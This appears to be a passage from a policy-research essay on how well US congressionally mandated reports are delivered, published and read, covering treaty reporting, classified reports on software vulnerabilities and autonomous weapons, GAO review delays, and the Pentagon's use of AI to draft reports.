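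The State Department could not check for such omissions. Its treaty database does not record which agency concluded an agreement or when the agency sent it in. Its officials had to go through their records by hand to find that 19 agencies were responsible for the 90 late items. Officials from the agencies with the most late items gave reasons including slow delivery of signed paper copies from foreign governments, staff turnover, and arguments over whether an instrument counted.

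Every month the department asks agencies for their non-binding instruments, but tells them to reply only if they have any. Silence can therefore mean that an agency had nothing to report or that someone forgot. This would be easy to fix. GAO recommended that the department periodically ask agencies to confirm that they have sent everything or have nothing to send. The department refused, calling this unreasonable. According to Hollis, it also objected that nobody had asked for anything similar for its 500 other mandated reports. Most mandated reports do lack such a check, which is a good reason to introduce one.

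Hollis argues that reporting has worsened since March 2025, and that the second Trump administration has declined to publish or explain many agreements. His article appeared in *Lawfare*, which is suing the government over this. The next audit should give a more neutral measure.

### Matching the official list with the repository

The closest equivalent to a full check of other mandated reports comes from the Congressional Data Coalition. In July 2026, it published a comparison of the 3,297 requirements on the Clerk's list with the 1,057 reports that agencies had deposited in the GovInfo repository since October 2023.

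The two records shared no identification number, so the group had to match them indirectly. It first compared legal citations, which matched 22 percent of the reports. Then it had a language model look for the requirement on the Clerk's list that corresponded to each deposited report, and checked the proposed matches for shared citations, shared words and the same agency. That raised the share to 62 percent, or 659 reports. Because many requirements produce a report every year, these 659 belonged to only 266 requirements. So 8 percent of the requirements on the list had at least one report in the repository.

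A mistake in the data can easily look like a failure to comply. The group's software at first skipped six pages of the Clerk's 476-page document because they had a different layout. Those pages held 47 requirements, including all of those for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group also asked a language model to recall which law required a given report, but dropped the method because the model was right in one case out of eight. The group still plans to verify 426 matches that rest on the model's suggestions.

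The 395 reports that matched nothing, 37 percent of the total, correspond to 298 requirements that may be missing from the Clerk's list. The group regards 68 of these as well supported, because the report cites a law that appears nowhere on the list. One of the 68 is for *The Condition of Education*, a well-known annual report from the Department of Education. Another 58 may be matches that the group missed, and it hasn't yet identified the legal basis for the other 172. Even if all 298 were genuine, adding them would bring the share of requirements with a deposit only to about 16 percent.

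Agencies don't necessarily ignore more than 80 percent of their requirements. Some reports weren't due in the period because they come at long intervals or because the event that triggers them hadn't happened. The deposit law also covers reports addressed to a whole chamber however old the requirement is, but it covers reports addressed to committees only under newer laws, and it exempts several committees entirely. The Congressional Data Coalition tried strict and generous readings of these rules, and under all of them, most of the requirements that plausibly called for a deposit had none.

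An agency may also send Congress a report without depositing it, so public collections can understate delivery. In the vehicle-safety audit, GAO had copies of all 19 reports and proof that Congress had received them. But when the auditors searched NHTSA's website and the transport department's research database in March 2022, they found one possible match. A researcher relying on those sites would have put the agency's delivery rate at about 5 percent instead of 100. NHTSA had posted all 19 reports by August 2023, after the auditors recommended it.

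Ho and colleagues' estimate of California's unfiled reports has a similar weakness. Proving that a report is missing requires asking both the committee that should have received it and the agency that should have written it. The NHTSA auditors asked the agency about 19 reports, but nobody has done this for the 3,297 California reports.

### Does withholding money work?

Congress has twice tried to enforce the Case-Zablocki Act by withholding funds. A 1987 law barred the government from spending anything to carry out an agreement that the State Department had not sent to Congress within 60 days, until the department sent the text. The restriction applied in 1988 and 1989, and Congress revived it for 2005 to 2007 after learning about the 600 missing agreements.

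Hathaway and colleagues collected figures on late agreements from before and after both restrictions:

| Period | Share sent late | Funding restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 132 of 520 (25%) | None |
| 1981 | 99 of 368 (27%) | None |
| 1993–1999 | 13.5% | Expired in 1989 |
| 2006–2013 | About 40% | In force until 2007 |

The late share had halved by the 1990s, but the first restriction had expired years earlier, so the drop is weak evidence that the restriction worked. The 13.5 percent also covers only the agreements that the department sent. Some of the 600 missing agreements, which dated back to 1997, probably belong in this period, but they aren't counted as late.

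The late share was the highest in the table, at 40 percent, after the second restriction took effect. That figure is based on the State Department's own notes on which agreements were late, and it combines less than two years under the restriction with more than five years without it. The department may also have been clearing a backlog of old agreements. These figures therefore can't show what the second restriction did while it lasted, but they suggest that any improvement was temporary.

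Another change may have mattered more. From 1978 the President had to send Congress a yearly explanation of every late agreement. That requirement lapsed in 2000 under a law meant to cut unnecessary reports, and the share of agreements that were late then rose sharply. But a quarter of agreements were late in 1978 and 1981, when the requirement was in force, so it was not a strong deterrent either.

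The design of the restriction helps explain why its effect is hard to see. It ended as soon as the department sent the text, so an agency lost nothing if it didn't need the money before then. It did not affect agreements that required no spending, and it could not be enforced against agreements that Congress didn't know about.

Hollis recalls that the two episodes were unpleasant for the department's lawyers but didn't produce real oversight. He still thinks officials have too little reason to report unless funding is delayed, because their careers depend on negotiating agreements and not on the paperwork afterwards. With no money at stake, the late share in the 2026 audit was 29 percent, compared with 40 percent from 2006 to 2013, even though the department now has to report twice and usually has less time. The improvement is uncertain, however, because the auditors calculated lateness from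 the dates, while the earlier figure depends on the department's notes.

A more recent restriction, in the final version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, would withhold about a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon supplied certain material, Deseret News reported shortly before the House vote. The best-known item was the unedited video of a September strike on an alleged drug boat, in which a second attack killed the survivors of the first. Most of the other conditions concerned overdue quarterly reports and reports on the lessons of the war in Ukraine.

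This restriction is harder to wait out than the restrictions on agreements, because the Secretary needs to travel and knows exactly what will release the money. That account was written before the vote, so it describes Congress's threat but not whether it worked.

Such a restriction also takes a lot of political effort, which legislators are likely to make only for documents they already know they want. Some senators had seen the boat video at a classified briefing and disagreed about what it showed, so the committees had a strong reason to demand it. A routine report on a little-known hazard gets no such publicity. When the State Department stopped sending Congress some of its agreements in 1997, no committee found out for seven years, and Congress could not consider withholding money until then.

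## Classified and unpublished reports: who is able to read them

A funding restriction can force an agency to submit a report, but it doesn't determine who may read it. The report may be classified, go only to a few committees, or stay in the agency's files because no law requires anyone to post it. Outsiders can't tell any of these reports from one that was never written, which is one reason the GovInfo repository matched so few of the requirements on the Clerk's list.

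### What agencies must publish

The Department of Defense has its own publication rule, section 122a of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Public availability of Department of Defense reports required by law*. It requires the Secretary to post, "to the maximum extent practicable", every report that the department must by law send to Congress. A report is exempt if it contains classified information, proprietary information, anything exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, or anything else the Secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security. These exemptions are broad. The Freedom of Information Act alone protects trade secrets and many internal deliberations, and the last exemption lets the Secretary decide whether to withhold reports about the Secretary's own department.

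The exemptions also apply to whole reports. If a 60-page report contains one classified paragraph, section 122a doesn't require the department to post the rest. Putting the classified material in a separate annex should solve this, but the section doesn't specify whether an annex counts as part of the report.

Section 122a also requires the department to publish a summary every January and July of all the reports it sent Congress under a statute in the previous six months, with each one's title, delivery date and legal basis. This duty has no exemption for classified reports, so a complete summary would let an outsider tell a classified report from one that was never delivered.

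The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act applies to agencies generally, but it excludes many reports. According to GPO's guidance, agencies should not deposit reports by inspectors general or intelligence agencies, reports that are sensitive for law enforcement, or reports that describe the executive branch's information-security policies or activities. They also should not deposit any report that a statute directs to the Armed Services, Appropriations or intelligence committees of either chamber, to Senate Foreign Relations, or to House Foreign Affairs.

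The exemption is broad mainly because of the words "one or more". If Congress orders a report on military AI for both the Armed Services and the Commerce committees, the report stays out of the repository because Armed Services is on the list. More than half of the new requirements of 2017 and 2018 came from defence and appropriations laws, so the exemption probably covers a large share of all mandated reports. Military technology is likely to be one of the subjects the repository covers least.

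The Act also covers older reports less fully. If a report is addressed only to a committee, the Act covers it only if a newer law requires the report. Agencies may choose whether to deposit reports they sent to Congress before 22 December 2022. A paper report sent to a committee in the 1990s will stay on paper unless someone decides to scan it.

Even reports the Act covers appear in the repository late, because agencies deposit them 30 to 60 days after sending them to Congress and GPO then has 30 days to publish them. If an official has to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before acting, the public can't find the notification in the repository until the wait is over.

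Finally, a committee chair can have a report to that committee withheld by writing to GPO. GPO publishes the letter, and readers can find such letters by searching the collection for titles containing "withheld". The other exemptions produce no comparable record. Each agency decides whether a report is exempt, and GPO advises it to ask its own lawyers.

### Who in Congress can read a secret report

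Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because their office entitles them to see classified information, but in practice the committee that holds a report controls who sees it. Staff need both a clearance and a reason to read the particular document. The House has generally limited each member's personal office to two cleared aides, and committees that handle classified material have more. Neither chamber appears to publish a regular count of its cleared staff.

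A member from another committee normally has to read a classified report in a secure room. Afterwards the member can't discuss it with an engineer at a university or with an uncleared aide, even the one who handles the subject. Reports to the two intelligence committees have the fewest readers. Fewer than one member in ten sits on either committee, and each committee decides whether anyone else may see its papers.

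A member who learns something alarming in this way can still question officials in a closed hearing, ask the agency to declassify the information, or propose a law whose text reveals none of it. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause also protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on it in 1971 after reading aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause covered the reading but not Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher.

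A member's own chamber can still punish a disclosure. The Senate has had a formal process for releasing classified information since 1976, when Senate Resolution 400 created its intelligence committee. The committee can vote to release information, the President has five days to object, and the full Senate can then decide. Few members would use this process for a technical hazard that their voters have never heard of.

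### The software flaws the government keeps

US agencies look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. An agency that finds one can tell the maker, who can then fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. Keeping it secret leaves everyone who runs the software exposed. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), an article in the Virginia Journal of Law & Technology, uses the WannaCry and NotPetya malware to illustrate the stakes.

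The government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article on a cybersecurity news site, describes the process. The agency that found the flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it. The other agencies, some of which hack and some of which defend networks, have five days to respond. If they disagree, a board votes. Each year, the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret. Flaws that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement, or got from a foreign government on similar terms, do not go through the VEP.

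The government set up the VEP in 2010 and kept its existence secret until 2014. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the National Security Agency was reviewing the software flaws it knew about, and not in the way the charter required. No report was due to Congress or the public at the time, so neither could have noticed the problem from a missing report.

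In 2019, Congress added a requirement to the U.S. Code, *Reports on intelligence community participation in vulnerabilities equities process of Federal Government*, that the Director of National Intelligence send the intelligence committees a classified report every year. The report gives the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review, the number they disclosed, and the number that skipped review, by category. The Director must also publish an unclassified appendix giving the number disclosed and how many of those the government knows have since been patched.

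The law requires only counts, even in the classified report. The committees can use these to estimate how many flaws the government kept, but the report doesn't have to cover how dangerous those flaws are or how long the government has had them.

The public has seen one appendix, for fiscal 2023, which Senator Ron Wyden published as the Biden administration was ending. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is a few sentences long. It reports that 39 flaws were disclosed, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were from earlier years and had been reconsidered by the board. It lists the number patched as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. It also cites the wrong section of the law, 6270 instead of 6720, so anyone matching reports to requirements by citation would miss it.

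The missing patch figure is evidence against the idea that a reporting requirement works by focusing attention inside an agency. Congress had been asking for this number since 2019, and years later the agencies still weren't collecting it. The software's maker does the patching, though, so an agency would have to go back and check.

The figure of 39 is also hard to interpret because the number of flaws reviewed is in the classified report. Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews. The 39 disclosed in 2023 would be about 90 percent if agencies reviewed 43 flaws, but 39 percent if they reviewed 100. The 10 reconsidered flaws show that the government had been holding at least that many for a year or more. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who has advised the government, inferred that the board had previously judged the risk too small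 to stop using them.

According to Zero Day, the Director should have published appendices going back to 2018. Some may be legitimately missing, since the law lets the Director skip a year if another report has already given Congress the same information. The Director only has to tell the intelligence committees, not the public, when this happens.

Wyden, who sits on the Senate intelligence committee, is the only member known to have acted on the report. An aide told Zero Day that even the classified versions don't allow proper oversight. The aide wanted the public to know how many decisions were unanimous, and how often agencies that hack outvoted agencies that defend. Only the reporting is required by law, and a president can still change the VEP itself. Daniel and Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, have since called for changes to it. In *After the Flood*, Healey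 and Daniel (2026) expect AI to lead to many more newly found flaws. If they are right, the annual counts will cover many more decisions, and the committees will know even less about each one.

### Autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, lets officials waive its senior review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said no weapon had yet needed the review.

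The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that under the fiscal 2024 NDAA, the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and give the reasons. Congress also gets an annual report under section 1066 until the end of 2029. According to AGORA's summary, the report must list the weapons that officials have approved, refused, exempted by waiver or still have under review, with dates.

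This is a much better requirement than the one for software flaws because it requires a list of individual cases. A committee that reads the list can ask why a particular weapon got a waiver. But a weapon that falls outside the Pentagon's own definition won't appear even in the classified annex.

Anyone can read the directive and the two reporting provisions. The first section 1066 report was due in December 2025, but no public copy appears to exist. The repository excludes it because it goes to the defence committees. Section 122a would require the Pentagon to post an unclassified version, unless the Secretary invoked an exemption. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the report was late, secret or just not posted.

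In July 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs proposed that the Pentagon notify Congress whenever it issues a waiver, instead of leaving Congress to find out from the annual list. The House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #2* (2025) includes her amendment alongside about 20 other requests for reports and briefings.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

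The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's Armed Services Committee and its defence appropriations subcommittee respectively. Both sit on committees entitled to the section 1066 report. Perhaps they read it and found something that worried them, but they may equally have acted on press coverage or the directive's well-known gaps. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell which. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to put such rules in the final law.

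### Would unclassified summaries be enough?

Some of this information should stay secret. A description of an unpatched flaw would help anyone who wanted to exploit it, and an enemy could use a list of autonomous weapons that failed review to identify unreliable ones. Officials may also be more honest when their reports are secret. An official who would never publish an embarrassing test result might show it to a closed committee.

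But secrecy also makes a report harder to check. In Milgrom's model, the salesman discloses everything only if the buyer can verify the claims and tell when something is missing. A cleared aide who doubts a technical claim in a classified report can't send it to an independent expert, and the agency knows this. The people best placed to notice that a report has left out a hazard often aren't allowed to read it.

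Unclassified summaries solve part of the problem. The law requires a public appendix on software flaws every year, so a journalist could notice that most years were missing, but nobody outside the intelligence committees could have noticed a missing classified report.

A summary is less useful for judging the decisions themselves, because the agency writes it and Congress has usually let the agency leave out the most informative figure. For software flaws, that figure is the number the government kept secret. Publishing it would have a real drawback, since it would give foreign governments a rough idea of the size of the US stockpile, but it wouldn't identify any flaw. The voting figures that Wyden's aide asked for would reveal even less.

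The Pentagon could do the same for autonomous weapons by publishing the yearly number of approvals, refusals and waivers without naming the weapons. Its spokesperson already gave one such number in 2019, saying that no weapon had needed a review. It would be reasonable to tell the public if that number has since risen.

### Secrecy review and Congress's own auditor

GAO's auditors have access to classified material, so they can check some of what outsiders can't. But GAO has no authority to classify information, so it has to ask the Pentagon, often the subject of the draft, which parts are classified.

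GAO also gives an agency a chance to comment on each draft. It usually allows the Pentagon 30 days, and by law it can allow more only if the agency shows that it needs the time. Congress was concerned that late responses were delaying GAO's work, so in the fiscal 2023 NDAA it ordered GAO to report on them every six months for two years. GAO recorded the date it sent each draft and the date the Pentagon replied, and compared its data with the Pentagon's. In a "sensitivity review," reviewers look for unclassified but restricted information, and in a "security review," they look for classified information.

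| Period | Drafts with comments | Comments late | Average days for comments | Average days for sensitivity review (number) | Average days for security review (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022–May 2023 | 42 | 21 (50%) | 34 | 34 (17) | 31 (6) |
| May–Nov 2023 | 76 | 42 (55%) | 35 | 40 (26) | 77 (2) |
| Nov 2023–May 2024 | 85 | 43 (51%) | 36 | 41 (26) | 44 (10) |
| May–Nov 2024 | 82 | 45 (55%) | 42 | 54 (33) | 74 (6) |

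Over the two years, the Pentagon was late with its comments on 151 of 285 drafts, or 53 percent. GAO (2025) concluded that timeliness had "decreased significantly", with the average time for comments up 23 percent and for security reviews up 138 percent. The increase for security reviews is weak evidence because it compares six reviews with six others. The increase for comments comes mostly from a few very late replies, as the median rose only from 31 days to 33.

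Those few replies were very late. The Pentagon took 182 days to comment on a draft about strategic aircraft and 145 days on one about civilian harm. For one draft in the last period, it asked for six extensions and missed all of them. GAO's second report also lists two late drafts about AI, neither of which needed a secrecy review: one on the Pentagon's AI workforce (50 days) and one on how it buys AI (58 days).

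The Pentagon told GAO (2023) that 30 days was unrealistic for so large a department and that it could not cut corners when protecting national security. It also complained that GAO's drafts did not mark which paragraphs were classified. GAO replied that it already sent a list of the classified sources it had used, and that officials saw the main facts weeks or months before the draft.

In its comments on the third report, the Pentagon claimed that it had been late only on drafts without provisional markings. GAO (2024) replied that 21 of the 43 late drafts had needed no secrecy review, so missing markings could not have delayed those. GAO began adding provisional markings in August 2024, and the Pentagon then reported that it had met the deadline for every draft that had them, though GAO had not tracked this. By then the Pentagon itself said that review by senior leaders affected timeliness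 most. Secrecy review takes time, but much of the delay would exist without it.

When comments are late, GAO can publish a report without them, as it did once in the first period and three times in the last. It can't do the same when a security review is late, because only the Pentagon can determine what is classified. The Pentagon did not regularly measure how long reviews of its own mandated reports took, so GAO's figures are the closest available.

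The semiannual reports were themselves mandated, and their addressees clearly cared about the subject, but the reports did not speed up the Pentagon's replies. An earlier GAO series, which tracked how promptly the Pentagon scheduled and held the opening meetings of audits, had a better result. The share of meetings that were late fell from 29 percent to 11 percent over four periods, though arranging a meeting is easier than getting senior officials to sign off on criticism of their department.

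## Surveys and statistical studies: are reports read, and do they change law?

Agencies record what they send and Congress records some of what it receives, but nobody routinely records what members and staff read. The evidence on readership therefore comes from interviews and from remarks by officials whose staff write the reports. Several statistical studies look for effects on bills or agencies' conduct, but they cover hearings and congressional committees' own reports, so they are only indirect evidence about reports written by agencies.

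### What legislators said they needed

In 1971 the Comptroller General wrote to members of Congress and committee chairs to ask for interviews about the budget information they needed. According to GAO's *Implementation Of Sections 201 to 205, 231 to 235, and 451*, a later progress report, the auditors interviewed 258 people representing 44 committees and 69 members. The interviewees wanted basic financial figures for each programme, evidence of what the programmes achieved, economic estimates, and information on how federal money affected states and towns. An annual report would have met some of these needs, but others required immediate access through a computer terminal. Congress also needed a way to find and contact whoever held the original data.

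People probably overstate how much information they want in interviews like these, because asking for more takes no effort. The 69 members were also only about one in eight, and presumably the ones who cared most about budgets. Their answers show what a keen reader would like to have, but not that anyone was reading what Congress already received.

The Treasury and the White House budget office replied in September 1972 that they would not put resources into meeting these needs until Congress defined them in detail. GAO judged that their planned system would give Congress much the same data as before, possibly faster.

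For a closer look, the auditors then worked with the House subcommittee that funded the Department of Housing and Urban Development to review three years of the department's budget justifications and the hearings on them. They started with the research requests, which the department had divided into three major categories for 1971, four for 1972, and six for 1973. Only one category appeared in both 1971 and 1972. Activities moved from one category to another, and similar activities sometimes appeared under two categories.

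Readers could not have learned from these documents whether the department was spending more on a particular research goal. That is a good reason to stop reading them, and an interview about information needs could easily miss it. The pilot covered one budget in one department, and a budget justification is not a risk report. But an annual list of hazards would have the same problem if its categories changed every year, since most of its value comes from comparing one year with the next.

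### Nobody asks the readers

In 1981, GAO found that nobody monitored how Congress used its reports. It proposed a government-wide system that would send each report to the people best able to use it and include a way to judge how useful the reports were in congressional decisions.

Twenty-five years later, Patrick Mullen's Virginia Tech dissertation, *Congressional Reporting* (2006), reached much the same conclusion. Mullen studied selected agencies, interviewed people involved in the reporting process, and analysed databases kept by the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate. He found little evidence that anyone managed the reporting requirements in a way that achieved their purpose. He thought the most serious shortcoming was that Congress and the agencies had no regular process for discussing the reports. Such a process would have given agencies feedback and identified reports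 that were no longer needed.

Without such a feedback process, an agency may not learn whether its report changed a senator's mind or went unread, so it has little reason to write a better one next year. But a lack of feedback is only weak evidence about whether reports are read, since a committee aide can study a report closely and never mention it to the agency.

Asking people whether reports are read could also give misleading answers. Committee staff have some reason to exaggerate how much they read, since overseeing agencies is part of their job. Agency officials have a reason to understate how much reports are read, because they could stop writing a report that nobody reads. Staff may also learn something from a briefing or a colleague without knowing that it first appeared in a mandated report.

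A recent claim that only a handful of people read these reports rests on weak evidence. TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can* attributed this conclusion to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The article quotes from a talk Michael gave in June 2026, but the transcript, published as Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), contains no such remark. The article also credits Michael with a sentence that another official had used in April. The claim could still be true, and many officials probably believe it, but the people who write the reports aren't in a good position to know who reads them.

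### Reports drafted by AI

Michael did discuss how to write the reports faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened an AI platform called GenAI.mil to its whole workforce, and by June 2026, according to Michael, it had 1.5 million users. He said an official who has to report to Congress every year could load all the relevant papers into it and get a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He offered this as an illustration and cited no measurement.

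The other public example is an anecdote. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, describes a team that owed Congress a report but had lost staff. He told them to use the platform and do their best. About a week later they called the result "the best report we've written in the past five years". The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report, so nobody outside the department can compare it with earlier editions. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, wrote that the quality of the Pentagon's AI-assisted work was still an open question. The department did not respond to her request for comment.

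AI drafting probably helps agencies deliver reports. Glassman said he was not going to tell Congress that there would be no report, and without it a short-staffed office might have sent one very late. But the gain in speed is limited, because the 195 hours saved are about five weeks' work for one person, and drafting is only one of many steps that can delay a Pentagon report.

The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. When the interviewer asked Michael about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, he replied that there are "risks in everything" and pointed to written policies and an hour-long training course that 50,000 people had signed up for. He was relaxed about the average employee's use of AI, which he distinguished from its use in combat. That attitude makes sense for writing a job description, another of his examples, but less sense for writing a report that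 may be a committee's main source on a weapon or a hazard.

The closest thing to a test comes from the Congressional Research Service, whose director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that it had spent two years trying out six AI models to summarize about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3 percent of the summaries met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

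This figure is not an error rate for today's models. Models improved greatly during those two years, and a summary could fail because it was clumsy or left out something relevant, even if it contained no false statement. Donfried was also asking for $1.6 million a year for better models and staff to run them, so she had a reason to stress how poor the existing results were. Still, the service has long experience of writing neutral summaries, and summarising a single bill is easier than writing a report from many of an agency's papers.

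A more capable model would still lack the information that the papers leave out. NHTSA's report on crash standards for heavy trucks, for example, was late because staff had to collect missing data. A model given only the existing data could have produced a fluent report on time and might have warned that the data were limited, but it could not have collected the rest.

AI drafting could also make some omissions harder. An official writing without AI can leave out an embarrassing test result by never mentioning it. If the model has all the papers and includes the result in its draft, somebody has to delete it, and the earlier draft may survive as a record. This works only if the official gives the model all the papers. Congress could require the agency to list the documents it gave the model, which would take the agency almost no effort and give an auditor somewhere to start.

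AI drafting also weakens the argument that an unread report is still useful because writing it makes officials think about the problem. The agency loses little by automating the work if staff spent the 200 hours formatting tables and rewording last year's text, but it may lose the main benefit of the report if they spent them asking engineers awkward questions.

The earlier example of a hidden hazard gives a rough idea of the trade-off. In that example, a report that reached the committee in usable form one time in ten saved 0.45 on average, and writing it inside the agency saved 0.9. The two effects together save 1.26 rather than 1.35, because the committee can add nothing in the fifth of cases where officials have already acted. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the report to a fortieth, as in Michael's illustration, but officials no longer learn anything from writing it. If the report cost 1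 to write by hand, using AI raises its net value from 0.26 to about 0.43. If it cost 0.5, using AI lowers its net value from 0.76 to about 0.44. The two methods have the same net value when the report costs about 0.83 to write by hand.

On these assumptions, AI drafting is worthwhile for reports that are expensive to write and harmful for cheap ones that make officials look at a problem. If officials keep asking the same questions and use AI only to write the prose, AI drafting is an improvement in every case. The calculation leaves out any new errors the model introduces.

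Easier drafting can also shift work to whoever has to check the result. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) relays a Politico story that AI-written bills full of errors were swamping the lawyers who draft legislation for the House. Committee staff could face a similar problem if agencies send them longer reports that nobody has checked carefully.

But AI might also help more reports get read. FedScoop reports that staff in both chambers already use several chatbots. Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that most staff use AI, after the phrase "Claude responded" appeared in the summary of one of her amendments. One aide could ask a model to search the thousand or so reports in the GovInfo repository for any mention of a particular hazard, which would once have taken months. The aide would still miss classified reports, reports the agencies never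 deposited, and anything the reports leave out.

### Are the reports a waste of effort?

Officials have complained about the burden of mandated reports for decades, and the number of reports has grown. GAO's *Statistics on Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1978) found that recurring reports increased by an average of 76 per decade between 1920 and 1970, and by about 58 per year between 1962 and 1978.

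The cost is much less certain. In 1980 GAO put the cost of 2,039 recurring requirements at around $20 million, or less than $10,000 each. It used the agencies' own figures, which it did not check and which did not cover every requirement. GAO's 1981 total was about four times as high for only about a third more requirements, which suggests that neither total is reliable. Even the larger one was about a hundredth of one percent of federal spending in 1980.

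Michael's illustration gives a rough idea of the burden today. If each of the Pentagon's 1,429 new requirements in fiscal 2020 took 200 hours, the total would be about 286,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 140 people. The true total must be higher because some requirements produce several reports, older ones continue, and the estimate leaves out assigning and reviewing the work. But the department has about 3.5 million personnel, so even ten times as much work would occupy only about 0.04% of them.

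The stronger complaint is that mandated reports take up the time of the few people who know the subject, often the same people who would otherwise be dealing with the hazard. A requirement that would hardly matter to the Pentagon as a whole could occupy much of a small office, such as the State Department's treaty office when it had only two lawyers.

Congress also has a limited number of people to read reports. Committees don't get more aides when they order more reports, and even the Congressional Research Service has a backlog of bill summaries. Until now, agencies' complaints have put at least a little pressure on Congress to order fewer reports. If AI lets agencies write reports with almost no effort, that pressure will weaken, but the people who read the reports will be as busy as before.

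Most of the attempts to cut reports that Pray recounts failed, partly because there was no readership data. The White House could not show that a report went unread, and committees could defend it without showing that anyone had used it. Asking each committee once a year which reports its staff had opened would give both sides better evidence, even if some staff exaggerated.

An unread report can still be worth producing. An annual report on a hazard may contain nothing new for nine years and matter a great deal in the tenth. Cancelling it after the fifth year because nobody was reading it would be a mistake, unless legislators would learn of the danger from another source. This argument could justify almost any report, so it is most convincing for reports that cover serious risks and are short enough to check quickly for changes.

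### Do hearings change what agencies do?

Public congressional hearings are a much more forceful kind of oversight than mandated reports, so if reports had large effects, one would expect hearings to have some too. Two studies have measured the effects of hearings across many agencies, with quite different results.

Feinstein collected 14,431 "infractions", meaning criticisms of agencies in inspector-general reports, GAO's lists of top challenges, and newspaper editorials. For each one, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on it within a year and whether the same problem reappeared in the data the next year. Problems that got a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to recur than similar problems that didn't. In an average year, 239 of 656 infractions continued into the next, and Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from continuing.

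His opening example begins in 2000, when Congress ordered NHTSA to set up a system for collecting manufacturers' data on accident claims by mid-2002, after faulty Firestone tyres were linked to more than 100 deaths. The agency made slow progress, and in February 2002 members of a House subcommittee sharply criticised its administrator at a hearing. NHTSA finished the first phase nine months later, and in 2004 it issued the first recall based on the system's data.

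Feinstein acknowledges that the agency might have finished the system anyway, which is why he compares thousands of cases. But committees choose their hearings, and he finds that they hold more of them when the threat of a new law is credible, so they may be choosing cases in which the agency would have given way without a hearing. A problem can also drop out of his data because editorial writers and auditors have moved on to something else, perhaps because a hearing persuaded them that Congress was dealing with it.

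Feinstein wanted a list of the problems from which Congress tends to choose its hearings. He took it from inspectors general, GAO and newspapers, all of which are independent of the officials they criticise, and left out agencies' own reports. He didn't test his judgement about where Congress finds its subjects, but if he is right, mandated reports are not a major source of hearings. The tyre case is consistent with his view, since the inspector general had reviewed NHTSA's defects office eight weeks before the hearing.

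Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied a single problem, improper payments, that they could measure in the same way everywhere. These are payments that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, such as Medicare payments for treatment that wasn't medically necessary or unemployment benefits paid to fraudsters. Agencies estimate the rate of improper payments by auditing a sample of the previous year's payments. Almost everyone in Congress wants the rate to fall, so disagreement about the goal can't explain a failure to reduce it.

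Ban and Hill found that the improper payment rate fell slightly in the years after an agency's official testified about improper payments at a hearing. The average effect of a hearing was about a tenth of a percentage point, while the White House budget office has described a cut of one point in a year as a success. For a programme that pays out $100 billion a year, a tenth of a point is $100 million, which is far more than a hearing costs but small compared with several billion dollars of improper payments.

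The overall trend was also discouraging, with the average rate for programmes that had to audit their payments rising from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021. Over that period Congress passed five laws on the subject and held scores of hearings. Pandemic spending may account for some of the increase, and nobody knows what the rate would have been without the oversight.

Committees don't choose witnesses at random here either, so Ban and Hill checked whether changes in an agency's rate before a hearing predicted that it would be called, and found no sign that they did. They also looked at other kinds of oversight, which matter because, as Selin and Moore stress, committees do much of their work outside hearings. Letters between individual legislators and agencies rarely mentioned improper payments. Statutes, presidential actions and appropriations committee reports had only weak and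 irregular effects.

The result for appropriations reports is the most relevant to mandated reports, because Congress puts many of its reporting requirements in committee reports. But Ban and Hill tested whether the committee's reports changed an agency's conduct, not whether the agency's written responses informed the committee.

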